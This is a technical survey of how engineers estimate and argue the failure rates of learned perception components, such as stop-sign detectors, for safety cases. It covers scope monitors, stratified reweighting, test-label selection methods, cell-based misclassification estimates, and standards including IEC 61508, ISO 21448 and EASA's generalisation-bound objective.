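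Studies of shift detectors often don't measure failures. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tested a method that detects when a program predicting other cars' movements meets unfamiliar data, such as rain, snow, or cities absent from training. Its main score measures how well the method separates familiar from unfamiliar scenes across all possible alarm thresholds. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it does not give the share of dangerous errors that a car with one fixed threshold would catch.

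Even artificial damage to an image can be hard to recognize. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 kinds of degradation to ten driving clips and tested a network that rates the health of the camera image. The correlation between its rating and a reference health score, which falls as damage worsens, was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but 0.12 for defocus and −0.16 for sensor noise. These figures are rough because the clips come from only two recording sessions. The reference score also depends on how Aher altered the image, not on how often a detector fails on it.

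Engineers can still use an alarm raised by unlabeled data to decide where to collect labels. If the fleet's images from one city suddenly look different, a few hundred labeled signs from that city will show whether the detector now fails on several percent of signs there. Ruling out a rise in the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 labeled signs.

### Monitoring the tested scope

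A safety argument can instead treat untested conditions as failures and limit how often they occur. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, divide all inputs into those inside the component's scope, for example public streets in Germany, and those outside it. Let *o* be the share of inputs outside the scope, *p* the failure probability inside it and *q* the failure probability outside it. The total is

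*x* = *p* · (1 − *o*) + *q* · *o*.

Testing can limit *p*. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so the cautious choice is *q* = 1.

The example is also a stop-sign detector. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be at most 0.002, and the engineers want 99.99% confidence in this. If the car never leaves its scope, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test of 100,000 images with stop signs. This keeps the observed miss rate below 0.15%, which leaves a margin below the 0.2% limit for sampling error.

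Some inputs may fall outside the scope, for example if the car crosses into France or the authorities introduce a new sign design. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.05% of inputs do. The test must then show that *p* is at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015, which allows only about 105 misses in 100,000. If 0.2% of inputs fell outside the scope, they would use up the entire target, and even a perfect detector could not meet it.

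Two kinds of monitor can relax the requirement. One looks for likely failures on ordinary inputs and catches a share *d* of them. The other recognizes a share *m* of the inputs outside the scope. When either gives a warning, the car can slow down or hand over to the driver, so only unflagged cases count:

*x* ≤ *p* · (1 − *o*) · (1 − *d*) + *o* · (1 − *m*).

Kläs and colleagues use a slightly simpler expression that gives the same results to the precision shown here.

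| What the argument takes into account | Highest *p* that meets the target |
|---|---|
| Test only, no inputs outside the scope | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of inputs outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| Also a failure monitor that catches at least 30% | 0.0021 |
| Also a position check that catches 49.5% of inputs outside the scope | 0.0025 |
| Also wrong labels on 0.1% of test images | 0.0015 |

The failure monitor caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, and the 30% is the lower limit on that rate at 99.99% confidence. The position check uses satellite navigation and catches 99% of the cases in which the car is outside Germany. These cases are assumed to make up half of all inputs outside the scope. The last row is based on the assumption that every wrong label hides a failure.

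The least well-supported number is *o*, the share of inputs outside the scope. Kläs and colleagues say that engineers usually cannot derive it from statistics alone and need expert estimates, which should be pessimistic and should rise over time as signs and streets change. If engineers use no monitors, plan for an *o* of 0.05% and demonstrate a *p* of 0.0015, but 0.1% of inputs actually fall outside the scope, the total rises to 0.0025 and misses the target. Fleet data can help limit *o*: if about 18,400 independent field inputs are all inside the scope, *o* is at most 0.05% at 99.99% confidence. The combined result is slightly less certain than each limit, because either limit could be wrong. Two limits at 99.99% confidence both hold with at least 99.98% confidence.

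The formula also gives the highest error rate the monitor can have. If engineers reserve half of the target for inputs outside the scope, the monitor's miss rate on those inputs can be at most half the target divided by *o*. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the last column gives the number of such inputs the monitor would have to recognize without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that it meets this limit.

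| Share of inputs outside the scope | Monitor may miss, target 0.002 | Monitor may miss, target 10⁻⁵ | Examples needed, target 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | all of them | 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | all of them | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

These figures assume that the detector fails on every unflagged input outside the scope. If it fails on only 10% of inputs outside the scope, the monitor can be allowed ten times as many misses, provided it is no more likely to miss the inputs on which the detector fails. With 0.1% of inputs outside the scope, the monitor could then miss 5% of them instead of 0.5%. However, a thin layer of snow on a sign may cause the detector to fail and also keep the monitor from flagging the image. If the detector fails on every input the monitor misses, these misses add 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the pfd instead of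 5 × 10⁻⁶.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If 0.1% of inputs are outside the scope and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, about ten out of eleven alarms are false. At five signs an hour, the car would slow down or call the driver for no reason about once every 20 hours. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary test images.

Engineers cannot measure the miss rate of a learned monitor in the same way, because the examples in the table would have to be a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs still to come, and nobody has such a sample. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend using learned monitors as a last line of defense but consider it questionable to include their detection rates in the calculation. Engineers can measure the miss rate of a position check, because they know where the border is and can test how often satellite navigation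 places a car on the wrong side of it. They can also do this for night driving, which a car can recognize from the clock and its position. A car cannot recognize a redesigned stop sign on a German street this way, so engineers have to count every encounter with one as a failure in the calculation.

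## Estimating failure rates with an operational profile

Even a test set that contains every condition found in use may have them in the wrong proportions. If engineers know how often each condition occurs in use, they can correct the estimated failure rate by weighting the test result for each condition by that frequency. Reweighting can't account for conditions missing from the test set.

### Reweighting by condition

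The engineers first divide the inputs into conditions, which statisticians call strata. Let *W_j* be the share of field inputs in stratum *j*, *n_j* the number of test cases there and *k_j* the number of failures. The stratified estimate of the pfd is

*x̂* = Σ *W_j* · *k_j*/*n_j*, summed over all strata.

Suppose the stop-sign detector fails on 0.1% of signs by day and 1% at night, and night makes up 10% of the test set but 30% of use.

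| | Test images | Failures | Failure rate | Share of use | Contribution to the field rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Night | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 10,000 | 19 | 0.19% | 100% | 0.37% |

The test score is 0.19%, but the estimated field failure rate is 0.37%, almost twice as high.

The results in different strata are independent, so their variances add up. Each weight multiplies a failure rate and therefore enters the variance as a square. With *p_j* as the true failure rate in stratum *j*,

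Var(*x̂*) = Σ *W_j*² · *p_j*(1 − *p_j*)/*n_j*.

In the example, the standard error is 0.097 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.18% to 0.56%. The night images account for 94% of the variance, although they are only a tenth of the test set. A random sample of 3,900 signs from the field would have given an equally precise estimate, so the engineers labeled about 6,000 extra signs because the test set had the wrong mix.

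The interval is only approximate because there were so few failures. The engineers can get an upper limit that holds at 95% confidence by dividing the 5% error allowance equally between the two strata. The exact 97.5% upper limits are 0.19% for day and 1.83% for night, and their weighted sum gives an overall upper limit of 0.68%.

Finer strata describe the field better but leave fewer images in each. Suppose snowy nights make up 2% of use, and the test set has only 20 such images, all without a failure. The estimated failure rate for this stratum is zero, and if the engineers put that zero into the variance formula, the stratum seems to add no uncertainty. But 20 failure-free cases are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, which would add 0.28 percentage points to the field rate.

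Each error in a stratum's weight shifts the estimate by that error times the stratum's failure rate. If night makes up 40% of use instead of the assumed 30%, the field rate is 0.46% instead of 0.37%. Sampling error in the weights is usually minor, because a car's clock shows whether it passed a sign at night and nobody has to label the image. With 1,000 independent encounters, it adds a standard error of only 0.013 percentage points. Data from the wrong season are a bigger problem, since a night share measured in June will be too low for December.

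Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each stratum is the same in the test and in use. If the engineers recorded all their night images on well-lit streets and the fleet also drives on dark country roads, the 1% is wrong even if the weights are correct.

### Choosing which images to label

Engineers can also use the profile to decide which images to label. A fixed number of labels gives the smallest variance when the labels are distributed in proportion to *W_j* · √(*p_j*(1 − *p_j*)). In the example, 57% of the labels would go to night images, and about 2,860 images would give an estimate as precise as the original 10,000 did. To use this rule, engineers first need rough estimates of the failure rates, for instance from a small pilot test.

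Researchers have looked for ways to save labels when a fleet has supplied many unlabeled images but nobody has sorted them into useful strata. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, start from the law of total variance. Let *f* be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, as before, and let *Z* be something observable about the input, such as the time of day. Then

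Var(*f*) = average of Var(*f* given *Z*) + variance of the average of *f* given *Z*.

If the labeled sample has the same mix of *Z* values as the field data, the second term no longer adds to the estimate's error. The more of the variance *Z* explains, the fewer labels the engineers need.

An obvious choice for *Z* is the network's confidence. Li and colleagues put the most confident 80% of images in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third, and gave these strata 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels. For three networks trained normally on handwritten digits, the variance was 20% to 38% of that of random sampling. They then trained networks on data with two digits' labels swapped, so that the networks made confident mistakes, and the variance rose to 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling. The stratum sizes and label shares explain the increase. If confidence is unrelated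 to correctness, every stratum has the same failure rate, and the variance is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25 times that of random sampling.

The team's preferred method uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead.

1. Divide the output range of each neuron in that layer into 20 sections, and count how many field images fall into each.
2. Label 30 images chosen at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five images. Add the group that brings the sample's distribution over the sections closest to that of all the field images, treating the neurons as independent.
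4. Repeat the third step until the labels run out. The estimated accuracy is the plain share of correct answers.

In 20 experiments with digits, steering angles and ImageNet photographs, the variance was 38% to 71% of the variance with random sampling. With random sampling, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these percentages are also the share of labels needed for the same precision. The average was about half. The smallest saving, about 30%, was for the most accurate network, which classified 98.7% of digits correctly.

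The saving should shrink further at the failure rates that matter for safety. In the day and night example, the second term in the law of total variance is only 0.5% of the total, so matching the mix of day and night would save almost no labels compared with random sampling. Halving the number of labels at a failure rate of 0.37% would require a *Z* that separates out 0.74% of inputs, with the detector failing on half of those and on no others. Li and colleagues suggest switching to confidence strata when accuracy is very high, but engineers would first have to know that the network's confidence is trustworthy in the field.

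### Looking for failures without biasing the estimate

A good network fails on few inputs in a representative sample, so developers learn little from the sample about what to repair. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) proposes DeepEST, a sampling method that looks for failures and corrects the estimate for the resulting bias. It chooses the first image at random, then chooses each later image by guided search with 80% probability and at random otherwise. The guided search favors images with signs of likely failure, such as low confidence or internal activations far from those the training data produces.

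The method weights each failure by 1/*q*, where *q* is the known probability of choosing that image, much as in importance sampling. An image that the guided search would never choose still has about a fifth of the chance it would have in a purely random sample, so a failure on it counts about five times as much as it would there. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but a few such failures can make it vary a great deal.

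The team tested five networks with 200 labels each and repeated every test 30 times. Precision is the inverse of the mean squared error, so a value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision. The combined version uses both confidence and distance.

| Network and data | True error rate | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Precision relative to random: confidence | Precision relative to random: combined |
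|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The version that found the most failures gave less precise estimates than random sampling for every network. The combined version was much more precise for the two networks that classify digits, where failures are rare and easy to recognize. It was less precise for the two VGG16 networks, but with 30 repetitions, chance can produce ratios between about 0.5 and 2.

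Guerriero and colleagues also ran the last-layer method with the program and settings that Li's team used. If the method halved the number of labels needed, its precision relative to random sampling should be about 2. It was 2.5 for LeNet-5 but between 0.83 and 1.05 for the other four networks, so the saving does not seem reliable.

Even the best of these results are too imprecise to check a strict safety target. For the first network in the table, 200 random labels give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a precision 7.9 times as high reduces it to about 0.25 points. That is enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one, but not to show whether a network meets a target of 10⁻⁴.

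Newer work often has a different goal. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask when to stop labeling. If a label costs *c* and finding a fault is worth *v*, their rule stops testing once the estimated share of new labels that reveal a fault falls below *c*/*v*. With labels at $2 and faults worth $100, testing would stop when fewer than one new label in 50 is expected to reveal a fault. In their experiments, the rule found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labeling budget. This is a large saving for developers who want to repair a network, but it left up to 35% of the faults undiscovered. The share of failures among the labeled images also can't be used as the failure rate in the field, because the images were chosen for being suspicious.

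*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a replication study on language models for code that measures separately how closely each selection method estimates accuracy and how early it finds failures. Each method gets 200 labels, and random sampling is the baseline. Like Guerriero and colleagues, the study uses an ordinary test set in place of field data. Such a study measures how well 200 labelled examples represent an existing test set, but not whether that test set represents the field.

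### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues apply the stratified sum to strata so small that all inputs in one should have the same correct label. The result is their probability of misclassification per random input (pmi). Let *Op_i* be the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λ*_i* the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Then

pmi = Σ *Op_i* · λ*_i*, summed over all cells.

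Their introductory example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network must classify points in a square with sides of length 1. They estimate the pmi in four steps.

1. **Choose the cells.** The closest two points with different labels are about 0.0040 apart. Cells with sides of 0.004 should therefore contain only one label each, and the square has 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability.** Kernel density estimation puts a small smooth hump on every data point and adds the humps up. The height of the sum at a cell's center, multiplied by the cell's area, estimates *Op_i*.
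3. **Estimate the error in each cell.** If a cell contains labeled points, their label applies to the whole cell. If it contains none, the network classifies random points from the cell, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. The share of random points with any other answer is the estimate of λ*_i*. A cell with conflicting labels gets λ*_i* = 1.
4. **Combine the cells.** The products of the two estimates add up to the pmi. Their variances add up too, if all the estimates are independent, and the upper bound at 97.5% confidence is the pmi plus 1.96 standard deviations.

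This gives a pmi of 0.489% and a bound of 0.490%. However, the published bound seems to add 1.96 times the listed variance instead of 1.96 times its square root. Using the square root would give 0.88%. The network's error rate on the test points was 1.80%, more than twice the corrected bound.

The third step can explain part of this gap. Suppose a detector has learned to recognize stop signs by their red color, and a cell around a faded stop sign contains no labeled image. The detector answers "no stop sign" almost everywhere in the cell, so the vote wrongly gives the cell that label. The estimated error is then close to zero, although the true error is close to 100%. Dong and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if the network fails badly in some regions, and suggest having people label such cells.

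### From points to images and vehicles

A partition like this is impossible for images, because dividing the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit into just two parts would produce about 10^236 cells. The extended method therefore trains a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimates their density. It examines only cells around images in the dataset and weights each cell by its density. Within each cell, it adds random noise to the pixels and estimates how often the label changes.

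Such changes can be extremely rare, so the method uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For one digit, it gave an error probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. That figure applies only to evenly distributed pixel noise, not to a new handwriting style.

The table compares the estimates with the error rates on ordinary test data. Adversarial training means training on images altered to mislead the network.

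| Data and training | Error on test data | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues regard the pmi as more informative than the test error because it also covers variations around each image. But they assume that the dataset represents the operational profile, and under that assumption the test error directly estimates the failure rate. At a pmi of 0.047%, the network should have made about five errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, but it made 235. The estimate also covers cells around the 60,000 training images, where the network errs less often, but it made about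 300 errors even on those images.

A more serious problem is that the extended method seems to count the profile twice. If the dataset is a sample from the profile, common kinds of image already appear in it more often, and weighting each image by its density favors them again. Suppose a sample has 70% day images and 30% night images, and their estimated densities are also in a 70:30 ratio. Day images then get a total weight of 0.7² and night images 0.3², or 84% and 16% after rescaling. For the detector in the first example, the method would give a failure rate of 0.24% instead of 0.37%.

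For CIFAR-10, most of the estimated pmi comes from errors under artificial noise. Adversarial training reduces these errors, so the pmi falls from 31.5% to 9.7% even though the error on unaltered photographs nearly doubles. An engineer who picked the network with the lower pmi would get the one that misclassifies more unaltered photographs.

The underwater study used a simulated inspection robot that had to recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The method compressed each 256-by-256-pixel image into eight numbers. Adversarial training lowered the pmi, but it also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. The ground study used a real wheeled robot and five traffic signs. There, mean average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training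 may make a detector less reliable when it lowers accuracy this much. They report the pmi of both robots only as plotted curves. In both studies the pmi covers only classification, so it doesn't measure whether the robot located an object correctly, detected it in time or kept track of it.

A further test used an 11-input decision tree that helps hospitals assess cancer patients with COVID-19. The estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This supports the sampling calculation, but both methods depend on the same assumption about which answers are correct.

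### What the cells assume

The cell size is based on the distance between the closest differently labeled pair in the dataset, and more data can shrink that distance but not increase it. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the distance in use and redrawing the cells if it changes. Different kinds of object may be well separated, but safety requirements often have gradual boundaries. The stop-sign detector must report unobstructed signs, but images vary continuously from a clear view to one blocked by a branch, which leaves no gap for a cell boundary.

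The method also groups images by pixel distance. Light fog changes almost every pixel but not the correct label, and may move the image far outside its original cell. Testing small changes around a clear image therefore provides no evidence about the same sign in fog.

Density estimation needs much more data as the number of dimensions grows. By the standard result for smooth densities, reducing the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions, 1,000 times as much in eight and 100,000 times as much in sixteen. Compression reduces the number of dimensions but can discard details that matter. If the eight numbers leave out how faded a sign is, the estimated profile cannot show how often faded signs occur.

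The profile may also be wrong or change. Developers often collect training images in balanced numbers, so that rare classes appear as often as common ones. Dong and colleagues propose correcting this with expert knowledge or unlabeled field data, and updating the density while the system is in use. However, the confidence bound for images includes only the uncertainty from examining a limited number of cells, and treats the density and the error within each cell as exactly known.

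Dong and colleagues doubt that any other reliability model for learned software could be as rigorous while assuming less. They reject ordinary statistical testing partly because there are so many possible images, but the zero-failure formula does not depend on how many images are possible, and it does not require cells. The cell model can show that a network is sensitive to noise, and an assessor could consider its result when setting a prior. Before using that result as a failure rate, engineers would have to compare it with a labeled random sample from the field.

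### Extending test results to the whole domain

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (UK Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024), Sahu and Carlan consider it difficult to extrapolate test results to the whole operational domain, because test data may be biased or unbalanced, or may contain too few critical situations. They propose adding data that expose weaknesses, and do not offer a formula for the extrapolation. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of conditions the test set covers, and add images where it falls short. They then check whether the detector does worse on the new images, and repeat the process with another measure.

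Sahu and Carlan tried this on a stop-sign recognizer, which missed 3.33% of signs in the original test images. It missed 32.6% when artificial snow was added to the images. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images reduced the miss rate to 7.9% among the snowy images it let through.

They also tested a network that marks railway tracks in camera images. Its test set covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels but had no foggy images, because fog was not among the labels. Artificial fog lowered the average overlap between the marked and true areas from 57.7% to 43.9%. The test set was therefore incomplete even though it covered nearly every pair of labels.

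If snow made up 5% of encounters, putting the recognizer's two miss rates into the stratified sum would give a field miss rate of 0.95 × 3.33% + 0.05 × 32.6% ≈ 4.8%. This estimate is valid only if artificial snow causes as many misses as real snow, which Sahu and Carlan leave open. Their process can also filter new images by how much they lower the score, and the miss rate on images selected this way is too high for the condition as a whole. To estimate the rate in snow, engineers need a random sample of the snowy signs that the fleet encounters.

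## How standards and safety cases use dataset evidence

Developers who have estimated a miss rate must convince an assessor that it is low enough and that it applies to the fleet. They usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards determine much of what goes into that argument, and they differ on whether software should be assigned a failure rate.

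### Software with and without a failure rate

IEC 61508 allows developers to claim failure rates for software. According to Daniels and Tudor, Part 3 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4. Annex D of Part 7 lists how many failure-free demands or hours developers need before they rely on existing software, but the annex is informative, not mandatory. Published versions of its table differ by a factor of ten because the one Daniels and Tudor reproduce uses the strict end of each SIL band, while the one in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* uses the lenient end. Developers who cite the annex should therefore state both the SIL and the failure rate they claim.

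The formula behind the table treats each run of a program as drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. Each ball stands for an input and is black if the program fails on it. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, this model is accurate if the program starts every run from the same memory state and someone notices every failure. The result then applies to inputs that occur as often as they did in the recorded history. The paper allows that weaker conditions might also be enough.

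Daniels and Tudor doubt that real software meets such conditions. In one of their examples, a program adds one to a counter on every run and gives a wrong output on run 65,536, when the counter overflows. After 65,535 successes, the 95% bound on the pfd is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the next run fails. If the program then recovers, its long-run failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the bound is correct as an average. But every car that started counting on the same day will fail at about the same time, which the bound does not show.

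A frozen network that processes each image separately has no such memory. The objection applies more to the tracker behind it, which carries information from frame to frame. For the network, the condition about input frequencies is harder to meet.

Other standards do not assign failure rates to software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but prescribes development methods for software. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) found in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that ISO 26262 does not address the special features of machine learning. Burton (2022) says in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that conventional software methods suit the programs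 that train and run a network but do not address the weaknesses of the network itself. For example, these methods can prevent a division by zero in the detector's code, but they are of little help when the code runs correctly and the network misses a faded sign.

### Residual risk in road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers that second case. It concerns the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but not well enough, or from foreseeable misuse. According to Burton, the standard requires manufacturers to define a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal and validation targets, which are measurable results that support the claim that the system meets the criterion.

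If the criterion is at most one hazardous miss per million hours, a matching validation target would be 3 million hours of driving without a hazardous miss, which supports the criterion at 95% confidence. Few developers can drive that far before release, so they combine several targets, such as a miss rate on test images and a limit on how long misses last. They must then argue that meeting all the targets implies meeting the criterion. Tambon and colleagues criticized the 2019 first edition of the standard for lacking strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO published the full standard in 2022.

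ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, was published in December 2024. It treats near-identical frames on both sides of a data split as a lack of independence, which directly affects the test result. While the specification was being prepared, Burton proposed that it refer to a causal model of safety, which links causes such as gaps in the training data to network errors and then to dangerous actions by the car.

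UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to document the evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, covering design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations, and to keep those documents up to date. A dataset audit or test score can serve as evidence, but developers still have to explain why it supports the particular claim.

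### EASA's objective on generalization bounds

EASA comes closest to requiring what learning theory tries to provide. Objective LM-04 in Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". They choose a tolerance ε for the generalization gap and a tolerance δ for the chance of being wrong, then show that

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where the probability covers the possible training sets of the same size. The objective sets no values for ε or δ.

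EASA describes the generalization gap as the difference between training error and expected error in operation. The mathematics covers only new data from the distribution that produced the training set, so applicants need a separate argument that this distribution matches operation. For this argument, Objective DM-07 requires applicants to verify that the data are independent samples from the input space, drawn according to the right distribution. They can use standard statistical tests, such as chi-square, for altitude, time of day or image brightness. EASA concedes that this approach may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all possible backgrounds.

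As an example of a bound, EASA gives the VC formula

gap < √((*d* · ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*),

with VC dimension *d* and *n* training examples. For a network with *d* equal to one million, bringing the gap down to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA says itself that bounds for large models are often too large unless applicants have an unreasonable amount of training data. It does not rule out that sharper bounds will become usable.

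In the meantime, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase. These bounds do not depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set in addition to the training data. For a frozen network, applicants can meet an objective about generalization theory with an ordinary sample-size calculation.

Several other objectives protect the test result:

- The test set must share no data point with the training and validation sets, and ideally comes from real recordings, with synthetic data added where needed.
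- Applicants feed the test result into the safety assessment and explain any difference between its metrics and those they used for LM-04.
- If a poor result leads them to change the data or the training settings, they may need a new test set.
- They analyze how much the trained model depends on changes in the training data, and may also consider random starting values, a main source of the differences between retrained copies.
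- If they move an approved function to another airport, LM-04 and the test objective apply again.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. An EASA paper for a September conference still lists it as proposed (EASA, 2026). In a separate move toward binding rules, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 for the individual areas of aviation.

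### The measured rate as a stand-in

Burton's model shows where a measured failure rate fits into a safety case. He divides each requirement into assumptions about the situation and a guarantee about the output. For the stop-sign detector, the assumption is that an unobstructed sign faces the car, and the guarantee is that the detector reports it before the car comes within 40 meters. The system is acceptably safe if, when the assumption holds, the guarantee also holds with at least the required probability over the operational profile.

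Since nobody fully knows the profile of a car in traffic, engineers use a stand-in:

λ = (test inputs that meet the assumption but violate the guarantee) / (test inputs that meet the assumption).

They then compare 1 − λ with the required probability. This formula gives every test input equal weight, so λ estimates the pfd only if each kind of input is as common in the test as in use. Burton wants test inputs that reflect the expected distribution, but he also recommends edge cases, which reveal more failures. Adding many edge cases to a representative sample makes λ overestimate the pfd in ordinary use. To avoid this, engineers can keep the edge cases in a separate test set or reweight the results.

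He considers direct measurement insufficient by itself and adds three kinds of evidence. Engineers test for particular weaknesses, such as long runs of misses or sensitivity to noise. They measure diagnostic coverage, his term for the share of the network's errors that other parts of the system catch during operation. They also document design measures, such as a more balanced training set. In his pedestrian example, comparison with another sensor may catch a missed person, but he lists no operational measure against misclassifying a detected object, so design and training have to keep those errors rare.

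Engineers need separate arguments that the requirement describes safe behavior, that its assumptions hold in operation, and that the weaknesses they tested are the ones that lead to dangerous failures. Burton calls the remaining inference a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible. His paper reports no measurements, so engineers can use it to organize their evidence but not to determine how much is enough.

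### A worked argument for the stop-sign detector

Suppose the target is a pfd of 10⁻³ per sign and the engineers tested the frozen detector on 20,000 signs. The table summarizes their argument, and its last column shows the upper limit on the pfd after each premise.

| Premise | Basis | Limit on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failing to report an unobstructed sign by 40 meters is the failure that matters. | Argued, from the hazard analysis | – |
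| 2. The detector missed 8 of the 20,000 signs. | Measured | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence |
| 3. The scorers overlook at most 1% of misses. | Measured with 300 inserted errors, assumed for other kinds | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4. The cases are independent. | Argued, because each comes from a different drive and street | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5. The test has the same mix of conditions as the fleet. | Measured for weather, light and road type, assumed for everything else | 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
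| 6. At most 0.02% of signs appear in conditions that the test did not cover. | Assumed, from expert judgment | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 7. The detector, the camera and the signs stay the same. | Argued for the car, assumed for the signs | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The sixth premise adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ because the engineers cautiously assume that the detector fails on every sign in an uncovered condition. The argument narrowly meets the target. At five signs an hour, the limit still allows one missed sign about every 215 hours, so the safety case for the whole car also needs evidence about a map or a second sensor.

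If the experts were wrong and 0.05% of signs appear in uncovered conditions, the limit rises to 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the detector misses its target, even with the same test result.

An error in the fifth premise can matter more. Suppose 200 of the test signs were in snow, and the detector missed three of those and five of the other 19,800. If the fleet meets 5% of its signs in snow instead of 1%, the estimated pfd rises from 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, before any allowance for sampling error or uncovered conditions.

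An assessor may also doubt some of the premises. With a uniform prior, the test result gives a 95% probability that the pfd under test conditions is at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor has another 5% doubt about each of premises 3, 5 and 6, the doubts can add up to 20%, which could leave only 80% confidence in the conclusion. To restore 95%, the engineers could allow each of the four premises a doubt of 1.25%. The test limit then rises to 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the total to about 1.06 × 10⁻³, slightly above the target. A larger test would lower the total, but the assessor would need other evidence, such as fleet recordings, to reduce the doubt about the experts' 0.02%.

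### Whether to claim a number at all

According to Burton, safety cases for learned components will need statistical arguments about the remaining failures, because the components are statistical models and engineers can often describe the conditions that trigger failures only in terms of probabilities. Quantifying the remaining failures also lets engineers work out how much a map or a second sensor must contribute to safety. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that assessors have successfully used this kind of statistics for protection systems in British nuclear plants.

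Daniels and Tudor believe that such numbers create false confidence. A rate holds only for the tested version on the same hardware, with an identical operational profile. They cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket as a case where a small change in profile from its predecessor had catastrophic effects on the software. They also object that the formulas require a test without failures. This is true of the simplest formula, but the binomial bound allows failures as long as nobody changes the software during the test. They mainly propose showing that software is safe before it enters service instead of relying on its record.

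Process evidence, which shows how a component was developed, is weaker for a learned component because reviewers have no written specification to check its parameters against. Even for conventional software, regulators may want more than process evidence. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA refuses to rely on it alone to guard against a shared error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls.

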